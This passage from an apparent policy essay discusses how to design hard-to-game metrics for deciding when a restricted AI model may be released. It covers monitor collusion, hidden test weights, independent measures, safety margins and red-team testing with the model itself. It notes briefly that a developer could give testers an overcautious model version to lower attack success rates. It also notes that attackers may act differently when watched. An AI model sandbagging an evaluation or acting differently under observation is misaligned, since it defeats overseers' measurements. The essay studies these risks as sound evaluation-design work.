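A test can lose its value if people can predict or avoid it. Zou found that air was cleaner on scheduled monitoring days. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for American air monitors that stopped recording when officials expected bad air. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with a similar pattern. A missed or refused test should therefore count as a failure. The hospitals in the 2026 drills had volunteered, and their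 coordinators received a page of advice on bird flu beforehand, so compulsory drills might well produce lower scores.

Testing without notice doesn't always help. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* cites a Danish trial in which unannounced hospital inspections were no better at detecting quality problems than announced ones. Perhaps inspectors look mostly at things a hospital can't change in a few weeks, whereas a drill depends on what a receptionist does in the first ten minutes. Australia nevertheless made short-notice assessment compulsory for all its hospitals after running its own trial.

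### Score the weakest as well as the average

Scoring the weakest providers separately addresses extremal failure, since an attacker can go to one of them. It also makes gaming the metric less rewarding, because signing up another hundred easy providers doesn't change the weakest providers' score.

The evidence for reporting results separately instead of averaging them comes from cases in which an average misled people, not from trials. In Manheim's example from education, a school district with a diverse population can have worse average results than another district even though it serves every group of pupils better, because the sizes of the groups differ between districts. Comparing the districts group by group avoids this mistake.

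Using the single lowest score would be a mistake, because the lowest of many noisy readings is mostly bad luck. If 200 suppliers all have a true score of 70 and readings have an error with a standard deviation of 10, the lowest reading will be about 43. Testers could retest the 20 lowest scorers. With fresh errors, the new readings would average about 70, while any supplier that was really weak would probably score badly again.

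A developer that wanted release could try to get the weakest suppliers struck off the register or moved into another category. Opponents would find it even easier to block release, since they would need only one bad supplier and could keep one in business for the purpose, much as Finke feared that somebody might stage AI incidents. Regulators could counter both tactics by barring any supplier that fails from selling until it passes, though this wouldn't reach suppliers abroad.

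### Choose and pay the auditor independently

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that auditors report more honestly when the audited company neither picks nor pays them. Such independence addresses the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, but China's experience suggests it isn't enough by itself.

Chinese city leaders' promotions depend partly on air quality, and some officials had sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In 2016, the central government chose six private firms to take over nearly 1,500 monitoring stations, and paid them itself. It spread each firm's cities over several provinces to make close ties with local officials less likely. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that the cities formed those ties anyway by buying other things from the firm that monitored them. The chance that a city had given its monitor such a contract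 rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

After a city signed a contract, its stations reported less pollution while satellite measurements didn't change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in those cities. Officials also took less action against polluting factories near the stations.

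A company that tests DNA suppliers could likewise sell consulting to them, or to an AI developer. A government could ban such business. Fisman and colleagues speculate that a ban might have put firms off bidding for the monitoring work, so the government would probably have to pay testers more. Somebody else would still need to back-check the tests, as in Gujarat.

### Keep part of the test hidden

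People who know exactly what a test contains can prepare for that and neglect everything else. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse this by extending Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A worker has two tasks, and only he knows which one he finds easier. If the employer announces how much each task will count, the worker concentrates too much on the easier one. No published weights get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

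The employer can instead announce two sets of weights, toss a coin to choose one, and reveal the result only after the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk then divides his effort more evenly to insure himself against either result. A DNA supplier that knew it would be tested on either its software or its customer checks, but not which, would have a reason to maintain both.

Uncertainty about the weights costs the employer money, because the worker wants to be paid for the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that published weights are better if the worker has no private knowledge of his preferences, if he isn't cautious enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer has little need for balance. The second condition is a concern for AI. A small supplier that would lose its customers after a failed test will probably be cautious, but a developer that stands to earn billions from release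 might accept a 50% chance of passing, especially if it can try again next year.

Most of the practical evidence is about published formulas. American law schools, which were ranked by a published formula, cut full-time places to raise their students' median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates. This shows that people exploit a formula they know, but not that hiding it would have stopped them.

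A hidden test also becomes less effective as people work out what it measures, so Manheim advises using it once and then changing it, like an exam paper. The officials who keep the secret may leak it, or pick the measure that suits them if they can choose after seeing the results. He suggests fixing a set of measures in advance and letting an uninvolved party select from it. The officials could also publish a hash of the selected test beforehand, as Anthropic does for software flaws it hasn't disclosed, so that anyone could later check that the test hadn't been swapped.

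### Require measures that fail in different ways

Satellite readings are much less precise than those from monitoring stations, but they exposed the Chinese collusion because city governments could influence the stations and not the satellites. A second measure helps against adversarial failure if the same trick doesn't work on both, and against regressional failure if its errors are independent of the first measure's.

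Adding measures with the same weakness does little to make a metric harder to meet on paper. Manheim gives the example of a school that tests more subjects when pupils are already cheating in the exams. Similarly, a DNA supplier's declarations about its software, staff and records would all be unreliable if the supplier lied. The supplier would find it harder to falsify the combined results of covert orders, inspections of its records and laboratory tests of its software.

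Requiring several measures to agree before release lowers the risk of wrongly concluding that society is ready, but how much depends on whether their errors are independent. If each of three measures has a 20% chance of wrongly indicating readiness, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8% if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 20% if the errors share a cause. Requiring all three also makes release less likely when society really is ready. If each measure correctly indicates readiness 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will do so only 51% of the time. Averaging the measures would avoid this, but a high score on an easy measure could then hide a failure on another, and interested parties would argue over the weights.

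### A safety margin or a better measurement

Designers could also leave the metric alone and set a higher threshold. In the earlier 70-point example, true protection R has a mean of 50, and both R and the metric's error have a standard deviation of 10. To be 90% sure that R is at least 70, the best estimate of R has to be about 79, which is 1.28 times the remaining uncertainty of 7.1 above 70. Since the estimate moves only half as far from 50 as the metric does, the trigger must rise from 70 to about

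50 + 2 × (79 − 50) = 108.

If better measurement reduces the error's standard deviation to 3, the estimate moves 92% as far as the metric and the remaining uncertainty is 2.9, so a trigger of about 76 is enough.

| | Error of 10 | Error of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for 90% confidence | 108 | 76 |
| Chance that a society with protection of 80 reaches it in one reading | 0.3% | 91% |
| Confidence that R is at least 70, if 10 points of a reading at the trigger are undetected gaming | 71% | 3% |

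Both triggers guard against false release, but the trigger at 108 would keep the restriction in place almost regardless of how well society prepared. A metric that stops at 100 could never reach it. The higher trigger also relies on extrapolation, because nobody will have compared the metric with real events at such high readings. *Embedded Agency* associates this kind of extrapolation with extremal failure. If the errors have heavy tails, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn they may, no margin is reliably large enough.

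Better measurement, such as averaging a dozen independent tests, is therefore worth a lot of money, provided some of it also goes to catching people who cheat. Ten points of undetected gaming ruin the accurate metric, as the last row of the table shows. The regulator could raise the trigger ten points to 86, but a society that has protection of 80 and doesn't game the metric would then have only a 2% chance of reaching it.

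### Let testers use the restricted model

Even with all these remedies, a metric can still measure defences against the wrong attacker, one who doesn't have the restricted AI model. Authorised testers could fix this by using the restricted model against defended systems, with the owners' consent, and recording how often they succeed.

*Proposal*, a 2026 forum post, outlines a "Glasswing Standard" under which an agreed group of organisations would get early access to each new model and regularly publish their opinions on whether it was safe to release. Over time, outsiders could see whose judgement had been good. Later, governments might formalise the process by measuring how well systems resist testers who use the same model, and by waiting until reports of new flaws had become rare before release.

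A trickle of newly found flaws could also mean that the testers got bored or ran out of money. One way to check is to plant some flaws. If the testers find 8 of 10 planted flaws and 40 real ones, there are probably about 50 real flaws, including about 10 not yet found. This estimate works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

Testers also need many attempts before a run of failures is good evidence of a low success rate. After 30 failed attempts in a row, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. The count should also include partial successes. In Finke's example of a closed trial, testers got harmful answers in many individual cases, though no tester got them in all ten.

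The developer has to supply the model, but it shouldn't choose the targets or the testers. A government laboratory could choose both, perhaps starting with the mock attacks that NIST plans for DNA suppliers. Early-access companies are less suitable because they may depend on the developer for business or want to prolong their exclusive access. One commenter on *Proposal* argued that giving early access to "trustworthy" people would in practice mean giving it to people with ties to powerful institutions. The post's author replied that access would last only two or three months and that the group could rotate.

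These tests can only be partly realistic. Testers can't risk shutting down a working water plant, and a replica will probably be tidier than a real one. The model also needs strict containment, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. In biology, testers can check whether suppliers stop an order or clinics recognise a patient, but they can't release a pathogen to see whether a vaccine campaign works.

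The success rate also leaves out deterrence, systems outside the sample, and what attackers will learn in the years after release, especially if they can modify the model. A developer could lower the rate by giving testers a version that refuses too much, and defenders could lower it by protecting only the systems they expect testers to choose. Even so, the success rate would be the closest available measure of protection against that model.

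### Three metrics rewritten

Building these remedies into the three common metrics would change them considerably. The thresholds here are illustrative, because nobody has established what level of any metric is safe.

| Metric | What to count | Out of | Tester | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Covert test orders that the seller stops and reports | All test orders, including short strands and jobs on benchtop machines; avoided tests count as failures | A public laboratory with no other business with sellers or AI developers | 95% overall, 90% in the weakest group of sellers |
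| Patching | Internet-facing systems fixed within three days of a flaw entering CISA's catalogue | All affected systems that testers find, whether or not the owner had listed them | A national cyber agency, on random dates, with back-checks by testers using the restricted model | 95% overall, 85% in the weakest tenth of organisations |
| Stockpiles | Workers who receive usable, suitable equipment within 72 hours of a surprise request | All health and care workers in the areas drilled | Auditors outside the health ministry, who choose the date, places and disease | 90% in every area |

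The new metrics could give very different results from the old ones. The companies in the MIT exercise would have scored about 3% (1 of 38) on the covert-order metric, compared with the consortium's claim of 80% of capacity. The new patching metric would include a server like the one missing from Equifax's inventory, if the testers found it.

These metrics have weaknesses too. Suppliers may learn to recognise the testers' false customers, so real laboratories would have to let the testers use their names. The patching metric still relies on outside scans, which have blind spots. Health officials could rush masks from a neighbouring region to the one holding a drill. Auditors could prevent that by drilling several regions at once, which would also be more like a pandemic.

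Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, asks for outside experts to review whether companies' tests of dangerous AI abilities are good proxies for the thresholds in their policies. He worries that companies will publish detailed results that nobody reads. The same kind of review would be useful for readiness metrics, and it could start before anyone knows the scores.

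### What if nobody can meet the standard?

Strict metrics can delay medical research and defensive security work. If the standard cannot be met, the delay continues indefinitely, even if the capability has meanwhile become available from other developers.

The confidence required should depend on how harmful each mistake is. Requiring 90% confidence makes sense if an unsafe release is nine times as harmful as withholding a safe one. If the two are equally harmful, 50% is enough, and the triggers in the example fall to 90 for the noisy metric and 72 for the accurate one.

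The ratio should be lower when a developer hosts the model on its own computers, because it can withdraw access, as Anthropic did in June when the US government ordered it to. Withdrawing access limits further harm, though it can't undo an attack or make users forget what they learned. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so releasing them should require a much stricter trigger. A government could permit hosted access first and use the record of attempted misuse to decide about the weights, though attackers may behave differently when a developer is watching.

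A review date would also help. Under Finke's proposed treaty, if the parties can't agree on relaxation conditions after five years, they may extend the restrictions by two years or end them. Painter describes a more permissive exception in early proposals for company safety policies. A developer could continue past its own limits if it thought the danger from other AI systems was already intolerable, but it would have to alert the authorities and call for government intervention. Any such exception gives developers another condition to argue about, so an outside body should decide whether it applies.

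### Metrics compared with discretion

Without a metric, officials would have to rely on their own judgement, which interested parties can also influence. A lobbyist who wants to change a published count has to get somebody to alter the definition or the data, and others may notice. Full Fact could recalculate Britain's testing figures because the government had announced a number and later published the laboratory data. The American officials who suspended Fable 5 had given no such standard, so outsiders had little to check their decision against.

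There is a reasonable case for discretion. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that vague standards make it harder to exploit the wording of tax rules and contracts. An experienced official can also notice a danger that no metric covers. Finke considers having a council of experts approve each relaxation, but he expects governments to disagree with the council about which risks matter most and how cautious to be.

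A bad metric can be worse than unaided judgement if it gives officials an excuse to stop thinking. The share of suppliers that have signed a pledge is probably such a metric, even if it reaches 90 per cent. The covert-order metric has flaws but still seems better than unaided judgement, because it is hard for a supplier to do well on it without stopping some dangerous orders.

Manheim recommends combining numbers with human judgement. A government could block release when the score is below the threshold and have a panel decide when it is above. Developers would then gain less from gaming the metric, because a high score wouldn't guarantee release. They would gain more from lobbying the panel, so it should have to publish its reasons and any payments its members receive from interested parties. To stop opponents from using the panel to delay release forever, the rule could set the panel a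 deadline and require it to name the specific weakness that justifies a refusal.
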